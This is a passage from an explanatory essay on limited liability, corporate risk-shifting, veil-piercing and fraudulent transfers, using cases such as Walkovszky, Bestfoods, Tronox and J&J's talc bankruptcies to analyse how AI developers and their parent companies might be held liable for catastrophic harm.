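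This study is in one way more relevant to AI developers than the thrift crisis, because Koudijs and colleagues found that even a partial reduction in liability made a difference at ordinary banks, whereas the thrifts with the strongest reason to gamble were already insolvent. It is less relevant to a large company with thousands of small shareholders, because the people making the loans in New England were risking their own wealth.

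### Distressed companies that became more cautious

Studies of companies outside banking have often failed to find risk-shifting. *How Costly Is Financial (Not Economic) Distress?* (Andrade and Kaplan, 1998) examined 31 companies that had sound businesses but struggled to pay their debts after borrowing heavily in buyouts and similar deals. These companies had a strong incentive to gamble, but the study found no evidence that they did.

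Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, studied 184 oil and gas companies, whose annual reports distinguish exploratory wells from development wells. In the sample, 26.4% of exploratory wells were unsuccessful, compared with 4.3% of development wells, so a company could easily take more risk by exploring more. Yet companies in the most indebted quarter of the sample devoted about a fifth less of their investment to exploration, relative to the average. To check that debt was the cause, Gilje also studied the oil price collapses of 1998 and 2008, which suddenly left some companies with much more debt relative to their value. These companies also became more cautious than the others.

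Gilje argues that the companies were cautious mainly because lenders restrained them. Risk fell most at companies with bank loans, debts due soon or strict financial covenants. No covenant in the sample directly restricted exploration, but a bank can demand early repayment or new terms when a borrower breaks a financial covenant, so borrowers have reason to comply. Companies that expect to borrow again also need a good reputation with lenders.

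These findings are compatible with the thrift crisis, since insured depositors neither wrote covenants nor monitored the thrifts. They show that owners with an incentive to gamble may not do so when creditors can protect themselves. The future victims of an AI disaster can't protect themselves this way, because nobody yet knows who they are. A bank that lends to an AI developer might restrain it, which could also protect the public. But the bank would worry only about its own loan, and might worry little if it held good collateral.

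### Franchise value

Deposit insurance had existed for about fifty years before it led to major problems in the 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, attributes this to increased competition. Until then, rules that limited competition had made bank charters valuable, and a bank that failed would lose its charter. As competition increased, charters became less valuable and banks had less reason to avoid failure. Keeley's term for the worth of a charter is charter value. A more general term is franchise value, the worth of the future profits that owners lose if their firm fails.

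Suppose that the firm in the first example also has customers and a reputation that are worth $40 million to its owners, but only if it survives. With this franchise value, the safe project is worth $60 million to them. The gamble is worth $55 million, half of the $110 million they would have if it succeeded, so they choose the safe project. They would do the same with any franchise value above $30 million.

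Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital and were less likely to default. Keeley's 1988 working paper used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Later studies, including some of thrifts, have had mixed results. Sharma, who treats size as a sign of franchise value, found that larger shareholder-owned thrifts took less risk after 1989. But older thrifts, which would also be expected to have more to protect, were no more cautious, and older mutuals took more risk. Franchise value is still the most important check on gambling by a firm whose potential victims cannot restrain it, because it works without anyone monitoring the firm.

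Franchise value has two limits as a restraint on risk-taking. A firm that expects to fail anyway, like the insolvent thrifts, has little franchise value left to protect. And owners can lose that value only once, so it gives them no more reason to avoid a disaster that causes losses many times the firm's worth than one just large enough to destroy the firm.

### Releasing an AI model now or later

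An AI developer can face this kind of choice without having borrowed anything, because a disaster would itself create the debt. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion. It can wait until it has made its new model safe and still be worth $20 billion. Or it can release the model now, with a 97% chance of being worth $30 billion and a 3% chance that the model causes $500 billion of harm and the developer loses everything.

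If the developer releases the model now, its owners have a 97% chance of $30 billion, for an expected value of $29.1 billion, compared with $20 billion if it waits. But the expected harm from release is 3% of $500 billion, or $15 billion, so the total value to everyone is only $15 billion, compared with $20 billion from waiting. Victims expect to lose $14.1 billion even after collecting whatever the developer has. If the owners had to pay for all of the harm, they would wait.

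This leaves out any benefit to the public from having the model sooner, and if that benefit were worth more than $5 billion, an early release would be better overall. It also assumes the owners lose only money, but in the most extreme disasters they could be among the victims, which would give them a reason for caution that limited liability does not remove.

With these numbers, the release is worthwhile for society only if the risk of disaster is below 2%, but the owners gain from it at any risk below one in three. Between those thresholds, they would profit from a release that makes the world poorer. Doubling the harm to $1 trillion would halve society's threshold to 1% and leave the owners' threshold unchanged.

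Most of the $20 billion is probably franchise value, the value of expected profits. The prospect of losing it deters the owners from a 40% risk but not from a 3% risk. They would refuse a 3% risk for a $10 billion gain only if the developer were worth more than about $323 billion. A developer worth that much still could not pay for the whole disaster, so a highly valued developer may be much safer than its inability to pay would suggest. However, this assumes that the gain stays at $10 billion, and a larger developer might gain more by releasing early.

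Several pressures could make the owners willing to take more risk. In general, they prefer to release if the risk of disaster is less than 1 − W/R, where W is the value of their stake if the developer waits and R is its value after a successful release. The table applies this formula to four situations.

| Situation | Stake if it waits ($ billion) | Stake after a successful release ($ billion) | Highest risk the owners would accept |
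|---|---|---|---|
| No debts or other pressure | 20 | 30 | 33% |
| Developer owes $10 billion | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Waiting costs it customers worth $8 billion | 12 | 30 | 60% |
| Even chance of running out of cash if it waits | 10 | 30 | 67% |

Rivalry strengthens the incentive to take risks when the first developer to release keeps most of the customers, as in the third row. If competition instead reduced both stakes by the same proportion, the owners' limit would stay at 33%. Society has no reason to accept more risk just because customers would go to a rival, since the rival gains what the developer loses. But if the rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, the developer's restraint may achieve little, and each can use the other's haste as an excuse. Similarly, in the thrift crisis, commercial banks copied the thrifts' lax lending practices to avoid losing borrowers to them,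 according to the FDIC.

Work on AI firms from 2025 and 2026 does not yet seem to include a formal model of this release decision. Trout discusses judgment-proof AI developers mainly as a reason to require them to buy insurance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that they assigned much of the responsibility for AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models. It also argues that the experts' estimates of catastrophic harm are consistent with competitive pressure against precaution. This support is indirect because the survey measured what experts expect, not how developers decide when to release a model.

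A shortage of cash can make an AI developer take risks even if it has no competitors. If the developer will certainly close unless it releases the model, its owners are in the same position as those of an insolvent thrift and would accept almost any risk. In related evidence from oil and gas, *Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020) found that heavily indebted companies completed projects early, even though this reduced the projects' long-run value. They did this especially before renegotiating their debts, apparently to have more collateral to show lenders. An AI developer that needs to raise money might similarly rush a release to have a product and revenue to show investors. It would have less need to rush if investors were willing to fund the delay, but new shareholders would also have limited liability, and in this example they too would make more money from an early release.

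## Taxi companies and chemical plants: when courts make owners pay for a subsidiary

The examples so far have taken a firm's assets as given, but owners can put a dangerous activity into a separate company and keep few assets in it. A company controlled by another company is a subsidiary, and the company that controls it is its parent. Limited liability normally protects a parent just as it protects an individual shareholder. Courts sometimes make an exception and order shareholders or a parent to pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. One of the best-known American cases concerned taxis.

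### Ten companies with two cabs each

In *Walkovszky v Carlton*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1966, John Walkovszky sued after a taxi ran him down and severely injured him. According to his complaint, William Carlton held stock in ten companies, including the taxi's owner, and each company owned two taxis and carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 in liability insurance per cab. Walkovszky sued the driver, all ten companies and their shareholders. He alleged that the companies were really one business, sharing financing, supplies, repairs, employees and a garage, and that splitting it up was a fraud on anyone the cabs might injure.

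In an earlier case, the New York Supreme Court's *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), 150 companies with identical officers held one group's 300 cabs. Claims handlers said they could offer no more than $3,500 for an injury, because the company involved had posted a bond of only $5,000 per injury and owned nothing except two cabs worth $2,300 each. At $2,300 per cab, the whole fleet was worth $690,000, but an accident put only $4,600 of it at risk.

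Carlton asked the court to dismiss the claim against him before trial, and the majority agreed. Judge Fuld's opinion starts from the rule that people may incorporate a business specifically to escape personal liability. A court will look past the company to prevent fraud or achieve equity, for example when the owner is really using it to carry on personal business. Carlton might have been liable if he had moved his own money in and out of the companies whenever it suited him, but the complaint did not specifically allege this. It did allege that the ten companies operated as one. If true, that would let Walkovszky collect from the other nine companies, but not from their shareholders.

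Fuld also rejected the argument that the owner should pay because the companies had too little money. He reasoned that if few assets and minimum insurance were enough to make an owner pay, thousands of drivers who each owned a single cab through a company would be personally liable too. Owning many such companies did not make a lawful arrangement fraudulent, since a victim's injuries are the same whether or not the cab belongs to a fleet. If the $10,000 minimum was too little to protect the public, raising it was the legislature's job.

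Judge Keating, in dissent, would have made the shareholders pay. Keating thought they had deliberately given the companies too little capital and then continually drained their income, although a large fleet with cabs on the street 24 hours a day was bound to injure people. The legislature required $10,000 of insurance, Keating argued, so that victims could collect at least something from owners who had nothing else, and it could not have meant to shield owners whose profits would have paid for more insurance. Keating relied on a California case about a girl who drowned in a public swimming pool. The company that ran the pool had never had any substantial assets, and the court was willing to hold one of its organizers personally liable.

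Keating's point about profits partly answers Fuld's worry about single-cab drivers, many of whom could not have afforded more insurance. But Keating's approach would have required judges to decide how much capital or insurance is enough for each kind of business, and Fuld had good reason to think a legislature would do this better.

The majority let Walkovszky amend the complaint. The new version alleged that Carlton and the other owners were running the fleet in their individual capacities. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968), four of the five judges on a New York Appellate Division panel allowed it to go forward, while the fifth objected that it still contained conclusions instead of facts. The fleet's structure was the same in both rulings, so the outcome depended largely on how Walkovszky's lawyers described it.

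### What courts look for

Almost no state's company law defines when a court may pierce the veil, so judges have developed the doctrine case by case. In 1926 Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, complained that the subject was lost in "the mists of metaphor", and courts still justify their decisions by calling a company its owner's "alter ego" or "instrumentality". In *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, Thompson (1991) recorded the reasons courts gave behind these labels in about 1,600 reported cases up to 1985.

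Courts ask whether the owners gave the company enough capital for the risks of its business, or later left it with too little. They also ask whether the owners mixed its money with their own, and whether it kept proper records and held legally required meetings. They consider how far the owners dominated the company, for instance by paying its employees' salaries or treating it as a department of their own business. They also look for some injustice, such as misleading a creditor about who would pay. Courts usually want several of these factors together. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) cites the legal scholars Macey and Mitts for the conclusion that too little capital is rarely, if ever, enough by itself.

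That is unfortunate for accident victims, because often their only complaint is that the company had too little capital. A company can keep perfect minutes and a separate bank account and still have no money to compensate them.

| Reported cases up to 1985 | Number | Share in which the court pierced the veil |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,583 | 40% |
| Contract claims | 779 | 42% |
| Tort claims | 226 | 31% |
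| Company with one individual shareholder | 276 | 50% |
| Claim against a parent company | 386 | 37% |
| Company with publicly traded shares | 9 | 0% |
| Cases under Delaware law | 11 | 0% |

The table gives Thompson's main results. Courts pierced the veil more often for contract claims than for tort claims, although most commentators had expected the opposite because accident victims never chose to deal with the company. One reason contract claims did better is that courts pierce the veil in almost every case where they find that an owner misled someone, and those cases are mostly contract disputes. But contract claims still did better when Thompson left those cases out. About two thirds of the tort claims were against corporate shareholders, which courts held liable less often than individual shareholders. *Piercing the Corporate Veil by Tort Creditors* finds that courts tend to apply the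 same test to both kinds of creditor but weigh its parts differently.

Not all later studies find that tort claims do worse. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen 2015) reports that the overall rate of veil piercing has declined since Thompson's study. The decisions are less arbitrary than their language suggests. Gevurtz's *Do Courts Get It Right When Piercing The Corporate Veil* examines more than 300 recent decisions in which courts pierced the veil. In about three quarters of them, the court could rationally have found that the owners had deceived creditors or improperly taken money out of the company, both of which a well-advised owner can avoid.

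Most disputes settle, and many victims never sue because their lawyers expect to lose, so the 31% success rate is not a victim's chance of reaching a parent's money. Thompson warns that reported cases may not be typical of the rest. Government agencies did much better than private claimants, winning 58% of the time, often because a court thought that treating the company as separate from its owner would defeat the purpose of a statute. A legislature that wanted courts to make the parents of AI developers pay could therefore help by writing that purpose into law.

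### A parent that runs the plant itself

A parent is also liable for its own wrongs, and a claimant who can prove one doesn't need to pierce the veil. The leading case is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a unanimous Supreme Court decision about a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. A subsidiary of CPC International (later renamed Bestfoods) owned the plant from 1965 to 1972 and polluted the site, as the previous owner had done. After a later owner went bankrupt in 1977, state officials found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste.

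The planned cleanup would cost tens of millions of dollars. CPC's former subsidiary no longer existed, so the federal government sued CPC under the 1980 Superfund law, which makes the owners and operators of polluted sites pay to clean them up. The trial judge held CPC liable, largely because it had chosen the subsidiary's directors and put its own officials in top positions there.

The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning. CPC would have to pay the subsidiary's share of the cleanup only if a court could pierce the veil under the usual rules. But CPC would be directly liable if it had itself operated the plant, by managing work related to the waste or making decisions about compliance with environmental rules. The trial judge should have asked what CPC did at the plant rather than how far it controlled the subsidiary.

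The distinction is difficult to apply because the same people often work for both companies. Courts presume that they are acting for the subsidiary when they do its work. A parent may monitor the subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming liable. It risks liability when its own agents' involvement is "eccentric" by the normal standards of corporate oversight. CPC's director of environmental affairs, G.R.D. Williams, had no position at the subsidiary, yet issued directives about how it should respond to regulators. The Court thought this might be enough to make CPC liable and sent the case back for the lower court to decide.

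A law article also titled *United States v. Bestfoods* objects that the Court sharply limited direct liability without defining what counts as operating a facility. The test could also discourage parent companies from helping with safety. Williams's work on the plant's environmental problems exposed CPC to liability, so a parent worried about lawsuits might keep its own experts away from a dangerous subsidiary even if they knew more than the people running it.

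### What the plants did afterwards

Before *Bestfoods*, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company was liable as an operator. Courts in some regions held it liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to, while those in other regions held it liable only if they could pierce the corporate veil. The ruling made parents much safer from liability in the first group of regions but changed little in the second, so Akey and Appel could study its effect as a natural experiment.

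They used the Environmental Protection Agency's records of toxic releases from 1994 to 2003, covering plants owned by 6,953 parent companies. They mainly compared plants that had the same parent but were in different regions, and they allowed for trends in the use of each chemical. In the five years after the ruling, releases into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the affected plants relative to the others, and by about 17% at those whose parents were publicly traded. Plants in the same regions without a parent company did not increase their releases, so a local recession or a change in public attitudes is an unlikely explanation.

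The plants became 15% to 17% less likely to change their equipment and production processes to reduce pollution. In Shavell's model, this means they took less care. Output and employment barely changed, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. The increase was concentrated among subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, as the theory predicts, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. Akey and Appel advise caution about this last result, since the weaker subsidiaries in the two groups of regions also differed in other ways.

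Around the day of the Supreme Court hearing, shares in parent companies with many affected plants rose by roughly 1% relative to other parents, which suggests that investors understood what was at stake. Nothing similar happened when the Court announced its decision, perhaps because the hearing had already made the result clear.

The study is strong evidence that a rule applied after the harm can change what companies do beforehand. But the broad rule, under which a parent paid for a subsidiary it controlled, was the one that had restrained the plants. Courts could still pierce the veil after 1998, yet the plants polluted more, so the threat of veil-piercing was a poor substitute. The effect was also fairly small. Other environmental laws still regulated how working plants handled waste, and weaker liability might have a larger effect in an industry without such laws.

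### Leaving the dangerous work to a smaller firm

Veil-piercing and direct liability can't reach a company that pays an unrelated firm to do its most dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argue that this arrangement is especially tempting when a hazard causes disease many years after exposure. The eventual damages may be very large, and the delay gives those responsible many ways to avoid paying, such as closing the firm before the victims fall ill. They studied how many small firms entered American industries between 1967 and 1980, and linked changes in liability law in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small firms entered risky industries. They conclude that large firms may have been shedding hazardous work on a significant scale.

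Their evidence is indirect, because an increase in small firms does not prove that large ones sent them the dangerous work. New federal regulation of workplaces and pollution in the early 1970s could also have affected the size of firms. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of state laws modeled on Superfund, supports only part of their reading. It found that small firms, which are partly sheltered from liability, may have specialized in riskier processes, but that their number had not necessarily grown. It also found that strict liability made accidental releases of pollution less frequent and less severe, once the analysis allowed for the possibility that a state's pollution record influenced its choice of liability rule. Any shift of dangerous work to small firms apparently did not cancel this benefit.

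An AI developer could do something similar by licensing its model to a thinly funded start-up that sells the riskiest applications. The developer would still be liable for its own negligence in building the model, but victims might find it hard to prove that the developer was at fault rather than the start-up.

### Making every shareholder pay a share

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders be liable for a company's torts in proportion to their stock. Under this rule, courts would not need to pierce the veil for accident victims. In the earlier example, a company with $10 billion in assets does $100 billion of harm. If its stock was worth $10 billion before the accident, the unpaid $90 billion is nine times the value of the stock, so someone with $10,000 of stock would lose it and owe another $90,000.

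Such a rule might discourage investment, because shareholders could lose their other savings. An investor with $500,000 spread evenly over fifty companies could pay the $90,000. But if the company did $1 trillion of harm, the investor would owe $990,000 on the same $10,000 of stock. Supporters of the rule can reply that investors ought to take such harm into account, and that a company whose expected harm exceeds its expected profits should not find funding. This reply is convincing for shareholders who weigh risks coolly, but those who greatly fear ruin might also refuse to fund companies whose benefits exceed the harm.

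The rule could also disrupt trading in shares. Each shareholder would owe only their own part of the damages, but a buyer with few assets would still have less to lose than a rich one, and so could pay more for stock in a dangerous company. Over time, such stock might end up with people who could pay victims very little. Shareholders might also try to escape liability by selling as soon as they heard of an accident, though the law could prevent this by holding liable whoever owned the stock when the harm occurred.

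California had a similar rule until 1931. Shareholders owed a proportionate part of any debt their company took on while they held stock, and this liability lasted three years. The rule dated from the state's first decades, so it evidently did not prevent companies from finding shareholders. It is weaker evidence about whether creditors could collect from shareholders, because Thompson could not establish how often creditors used it.

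Collection is probably the most serious practical difficulty, since victims might have to bring the thousands of lawsuits that LoPucki fears. Funds and other institutions hold much of the stock in large companies and are easier to find than individuals. However, a fund's own investors have limited liability too, so victims could take only what is in the fund. Federal law has charged many shareholders at once before. It formerly made shareholders in national banks liable for an extra amount, up to the face value of their stock. In *Anderson v. Abbott* (1944), the Supreme Court applied this rule to the shareholders of a company that held bank stock, who apparently numbered several thousand. Otherwise, anyone could have escaped the liability by holding bank stock through another company. Capping liability at the face value of stock makes it easier to collect and less frightening to investors,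 but it would leave most of the damage from a catastrophe unpaid.

### Suing the parent of an AI developer

Whether a parent company must pay for harm done by its subsidiary is a practical question for AI, since xAI belongs to SpaceX. Suppose a parent with more than $100 billion puts a risky AI model into a subsidiary with $10 billion, and the model does $100 billion of harm. To collect anything under a negligence rule, the victims would have to prove that carelessness by the subsidiary, the parent or both caused the harm. If only the subsidiary was at fault, they would also have to pierce the corporate veil to collect more than its $10 billion.

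A court would probably decide that question under the law of the state where the parent chose to incorporate the subsidiary, though Thompson notes that other states sometimes apply their own law to protect their residents. The victims would need evidence that the parent had disregarded the subsidiary's separate existence, for example by taking its revenue at will, and had used the subsidiary to commit fraud or a similar injustice. Showing that $10 billion was plainly too little for the risks of the business would help, but would probably not be enough. If the parent had improperly taken money out, the victims might do better to ask a court to undo those transfers.

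The same researchers, executives and computers might well serve both companies, and the victims could point to this overlap. But corporate groups normally share executives, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bestfoods*. Sharing researchers and computers would look normal too if the subsidiary paid a fair price for staff and computing time under a written agreement.

Direct liability seems more promising. The victims would look for evidence that the parent's employees had trained the model, chosen which safety tests to run or ordered its release. They could not use Superfund's rule about operators, which applies to hazardous waste, but the Court in *Bestfoods* also relied on the general principle that a company is responsible for wrongs its agents commit in its business. A parent is unlikely to leave decisions about a very valuable model entirely to its subsidiary. The difficulty would be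 proving that someone who worked for both companies made the decision on the parent's behalf.

Whether veil-piercing could make such a parent more careful in advance depends partly on how likely the parent thinks a court is to pierce the veil. The earlier example of a $100 billion disaster, in which a strictly liable developer with $10 billion took no care at all, gives a rough idea. Suppose that developer is this subsidiary, and that the parent decides how much care the subsidiary takes and could pay for the entire disaster if a court pierced the veil.

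| Chance that a court would pierce the veil | Expected payment after a disaster ($ billion) | Spending on care ($ billion) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 5.00% |
| 5% | 14.5 | 0.19 | 3.45% |
| 31% | 37.9 | 0.67 | 1.32% |
| 100% | 100 | 1.15 | 0.50% |

A rule that courts rarely apply can still change behavior when so much money is at stake. If the parent expected to lose as often as defendants did in Thompson's tort cases, it would spend more than half the ideal amount on care. Even a 5% chance of losing would reduce the risk of disaster by almost a third.

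The parent can lower the chance of veil-piercing without making the model any safer. Separate accounts, regular board meetings and fair contracts between the two companies might reduce it from 31% to 5%, and would cost far less than several hundred million dollars of safety work. Veil-piercing is therefore more likely to restrain disorganized or dishonest owners than a large AI company with good lawyers. A requirement that the subsidiary hold more capital or insurance before releasing the model would be harder to satisfy with paperwork.

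Direct liability is also harder to avoid, because the parent would have to stop taking part in decisions about the model. Many parents would not accept that for a product that much of their value depended on. But a parent that did might withdraw its safety researchers along with its executives, leaving the subsidiary with less expertise as well as less money.

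## Tronox and Johnson and Johnson: moving liabilities into a separate company

Carlton's taxi companies had few assets from the start. A business with large assets and large liabilities can reach much the same position by leaving the liabilities in one company and moving everything valuable into another. Victims then have a stronger remedy than veil-piercing, because a court can undo the transfer if it was fraudulent.

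### How Kerr-McGee left its past behind

Kerr-McGee started as an oil company in 1929. It later mined uranium, made a chemical for rocket fuel and treated wood with creosote, a preservative that may cause cancer. By 2005 its only remaining businesses were oil and gas, which earned an operating profit of $1.8 billion that year, and a white pigment, which earned $106 million. But it was still responsible for pollution at more than 2,700 sites and was spending about $160 million a year on cleanup, and 9,450 people had pending claims over creosote. These figures come from the bankruptcy judge's ruling, *Memorandum of Opinion, After Trial* (Gropper, 2013). Anadarko, another oil company, had considered buying Kerr-McGee in 2002 but decided against it because of the cleanup costs.

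At the end of 2002 Kerr-McGee moved its oil and gas subsidiaries to a new holding company. The old company kept the pigment business and every liability from the group's abandoned businesses, including its former gas stations. In November 2005 the pigment business, by then called Tronox, borrowed $550 million and sold stock to the public. It paid $762 million of the proceeds to Kerr-McGee and kept $40 million in cash. Kerr-McGee completed the spin-off in March 2006 by giving its remaining Tronox stock to its own shareholders. Anadarko bought Kerr-McGee a few months later for about $18 billion.

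The new Kerr-McGee took over about $2 billion of the old company's bond debt because the bondholders had covenants that restricted transfers of the old company's assets. People who lived near the creosote plants had no such covenants, so they were left with claims against Tronox.

Ineos, a chemical company, would have paid $1.2 billion for the pigment business without the old liabilities but only $300 million with them. Tronox could afford only about $90 million a year for these liabilities, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2009. Kerr-McGee had promised to reimburse up to $100 million of Tronox's cleanup costs, but the terms were so restrictive that Tronox had received less than $5 million by two months after filing. The government and the injured residents agreed to take some cash and any proceeds from Tronox's lawsuit against Kerr-McGee.

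### Intent to hinder or delay creditors

A court can undo a transfer that a debtor made intending to "hinder, delay, or defraud" creditors, even if the debtor deceived no one. Kerr-McGee had disclosed in 2005 that Tronox would carry the old liabilities, but Judge Gropper still found an intent to hinder and delay, because moving most of the group's assets out of creditors' reach would obviously have that effect.

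Few companies admit to such an intent, so courts infer it from suspicious circumstances known as badges of fraud. Oklahoma law, which applied here, lists eleven, such as transferring property to an insider, transferring it after a threat of a lawsuit, or transferring substantially everything the debtor owns. If enough are present, the defendant must show a legitimate purpose. Kerr-McGee had a reasonable purpose for separating the two businesses, because it believed that investors undervalued the combination. But this did not explain why the much smaller business had to take all of the old liabilities. Kerr-McGee's investment bank, Lehman Brothers, had proposed in 2001 to divide those liabilities in proportion to each side's assets, and Kerr-McGee's top managers had refused.

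Kerr-McGee also could not produce any analysis from the time that assessed whether Tronox could bear these costs. Its managers had deleted a board presentation's warning that a spin-off would be "Complicated under bankruptcy scenario".

### Fair value and insolvency

Creditors who cannot prove intent can still win if they show that the debtor received less than reasonably equivalent value for what it gave up and that afterwards it was insolvent, had unreasonably little capital, or could not pay its debts as they fell due.

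Tronox and its predecessor clearly had not received fair value, since they had given up about $17 billion in assets for $2.6 billion, mostly relief from the bond debt. Insolvency was much harder to establish, because it depended on the cost of pollution and illness that might lead to claims for decades. Gropper reached the following estimate for November 2005.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cleanup costs and injury claims, less expected reimbursements and tax savings | 1,270 |
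| Loans, pensions and other debts | 803 |
| Total liabilities | 2,073 |
| Assets | 1,223 |
| Shortfall | 850 |

Kerr-McGee argued that Tronox must have been solvent, because investors had bought $350 million of its unsecured bonds and $225 million of its stock. Other courts had accepted such evidence, but Judge Gropper rejected it. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *New York Bankruptcy Court Awards Billions in Damages Arising from Corporate Spin-Off* (2013) describes his decision as a break with that trend. He reasoned that accounting rules require a company to set money aside only for liabilities that are probable and that it can reasonably estimate, so investors who relied on the published accounts had never seen the full cost. For much the same reason, a high stock price would be poor evidence that an AI developer could pay for a disaster.

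### Counting claims that nobody has brought

For these purposes, a debt includes any right to payment, even if the debtor disputes it or nobody has sued yet. An environmental engineer testifying for Tronox's creditors reviewed 2,746 sites and assigned costs to 372. An economist estimated future creosote claims by identifying 26 more plants likely to attract lawsuits and assuming that one in eight of the exposed people living within two miles would sue. Past cases had cost $5,110 each to resolve, and the economist added 37% for legal defense. The total was $357 million in 2005 dollars. Gropper subtracted $100 million because the estimate overstated the liability at some of the plants.

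If a liability is contingent, meaning it depends on an event that may never happen, courts multiply it by the probability of that event. Otherwise, any firm that might conceivably owe more than it owned would count as insolvent. Gropper refused to treat the pollution claims as contingent. The chemicals were already in the ground, so the government and the residents could bring their claims without waiting for anything else to happen.

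### Time limits

The time limit in federal bankruptcy law covers only transfers made in the two years before the filing, but the law also lets the bankrupt company use the longer limits in state law. Oklahoma's limit was four years. The federal government had six years under its own statute, and an agreement with Kerr-McGee had extended that period.

Kerr-McGee argued that the important transfer took place in December 2002, just over six years before Tronox filed for bankruptcy. Gropper treated the transactions from 2002 to 2006 as one plan, so the four-year limit did not bar the claim. Otherwise a company could quietly move its assets, keep paying its old debts until the deadline had passed, and then spin off the indebted part. Kerr-McGee had mentioned the 2002 transfer in its annual report, but too vaguely to alert a creditor.

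### Who paid for the Tronox transfer

The 2013 ruling put damages between $5.1 billion and $14.5 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Bankruptcy Court Rules that Spinoff Was a Fraudulent Transfer* (2013). In April 2014 Anadarko and its Kerr-McGee subsidiaries settled for $5.15 billion. More than $4.4 billion of that was for environmental cleanup and claims, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Announces $5.15 Billion Settlement of Litigation Against Subsidiaries of Anadarko*. The agreement took effect in January 2015, almost nine years after the spin-off.

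The settlement was about six times Tronox's $850 million shortfall. It could be this large because damages start from the value of the assets the debtor gave away, which can be much more than its unpaid debts. The prospect of such a loss should be a strong deterrent. But the cost fell on Anadarko's shareholders, because Kerr-McGee's shareholders had already sold their company. Kerr-McGee's chief executive, Luke Corbett, made $60 million from the sale. Anadarko could have protected itself by paying less for Kerr-McGee, which would have shifted some of the cost to the sellers. It apparently did not foresee a loss on this scale, and neither did investors, since Quinn Emanuel reports that Anadarko's stock and bonds fell sharply within days of the ruling.

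### A subsidiary with a rich parent

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) also moved old liabilities into a separate company, but J&J could easily afford to pay them. Tens of thousands of people alleged that its talc powder had given them cancer, which J&J denied. In ordinary courts it faced years of trials with unpredictable verdicts. A bankruptcy court could halt the lawsuits and impose a single settlement on all claimants, including those who voted against it and those who had not yet fallen ill.

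In October 2021, J&J used a Texas procedure called a divisional merger to avoid putting itself or its consumer business into bankruptcy. Bracewell's *Texas "Two-Step" Forward, Three Steps Back for Mass Tort Debtors* explains that the procedure splits a company into two new ones, one with the valuable assets and the other with the burdensome liabilities, and that the second company then files for bankruptcy. J&J's second company, LTL Management, held the talc liabilities and had no operating business, and it asked the court to shield J&J from lawsuits as well, according to Mayer Brown's *Opinion Alert* (2023).

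If LTL had received nothing else, the claimants could have attacked the division as a fraudulent transfer. But J&J also signed a funding agreement that, according to Reorg (2023), gave LTL access to $61.5 billion. In January 2023 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the bankruptcy. It called the agreement "not unlike an ATM disguised as a contract" and found that, with access to this money, LTL was not in financial distress, as a company must be to file in good faith.

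Within hours of the dismissal, LTL gave up that agreement for one backed only by its immediate parent, then filed again. The new agreement was worth about $30 billion, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (2024), and LTL's chief legal officer admitted that LTL shrank it to answer the court's objection. Courts dismissed this case too, because LTL still had enough money. Giving up a right worth some $30 billion for nothing might also have been a fraudulent transfer.

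It is therefore hard for a parent to confine old liabilities to a separate company. If it leaves too little money there, as Kerr-McGee did, creditors can pursue the assets it moved. A company whose parent promises enough money, as J&J did, is not in financial distress and so cannot use bankruptcy to force a settlement. Other courts have been more lenient about financial distress. Georgia-Pacific used a divisional merger to create Bestwall, which took on its asbestos claims and filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina in 2017. Courts there refused to dismiss the case even though Georgia-Pacific could pay the claims.

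### Releasing owners who have not filed

Like J&J, the members of the Sackler family who owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, wanted the benefits of bankruptcy without filing themselves. They had taken about $11 billion out of Purdue in the years before it filed in 2019. They offered up to $6 billion toward a settlement on condition that it ended opioid lawsuits against them, including lawsuits by victims who did not agree to the settlement.

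In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that bankruptcy law does not let a court release owners in this way without the victims' consent. The dissenting justices feared that victims would receive less, because suing the family separately would be slow and uncertain. In this case the offer improved, and in November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a new settlement worth up to $7.4 billion from the family and the company. Victims who rejected it could still sue the family. But the ruling does not create new claims against owners.

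J&J tried to use bankruptcy a third time in September 2024, through a new Texas subsidiary called Red River Talc. A bankruptcy judge rejected the plan in March 2025, finding that there were problems with the claimants' vote and that the plan's releases from liability were too broad. J&J then gave up on bankruptcy and said it would fight the talc claims in the ordinary courts.

### Moving assets before an AI disaster

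Fraudulent-transfer law would work well against an AI developer that moved its assets after causing harm. If its chatbot had already injured thousands of users, the developer would be in much the same position as Kerr-McGee, and a court would count the claims of users who had not yet sued. The law offers much less protection against a developer that moves its assets before a disaster.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion and no debts, and there is a 1% chance that its models will cause a $100 billion disaster. It pays $8 billion to its shareholders. If a court treats the disaster as a contingent liability, it counts 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. The developer still has $2 billion, so it is solvent. The court might well count nothing, since nobody yet has a right to payment. If the disaster then happens, the victims recover 2% of their losses instead of 10%.

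The victims could argue that the dividend left the developer with too little capital. But courts have described this test as one for companies that are "doomed to fail," and a developer with a 99% chance of avoiding the disaster does not fit that description. The victims could also try to prove that the developer paid the dividend to keep money from them, since the federal statute protects people the debtor comes to owe after the transfer. The developer would answer that profitable companies pay dividends all the time. Even with good evidence of intent, the victims would probably be too late if the disaster came more than a few years after the payment.

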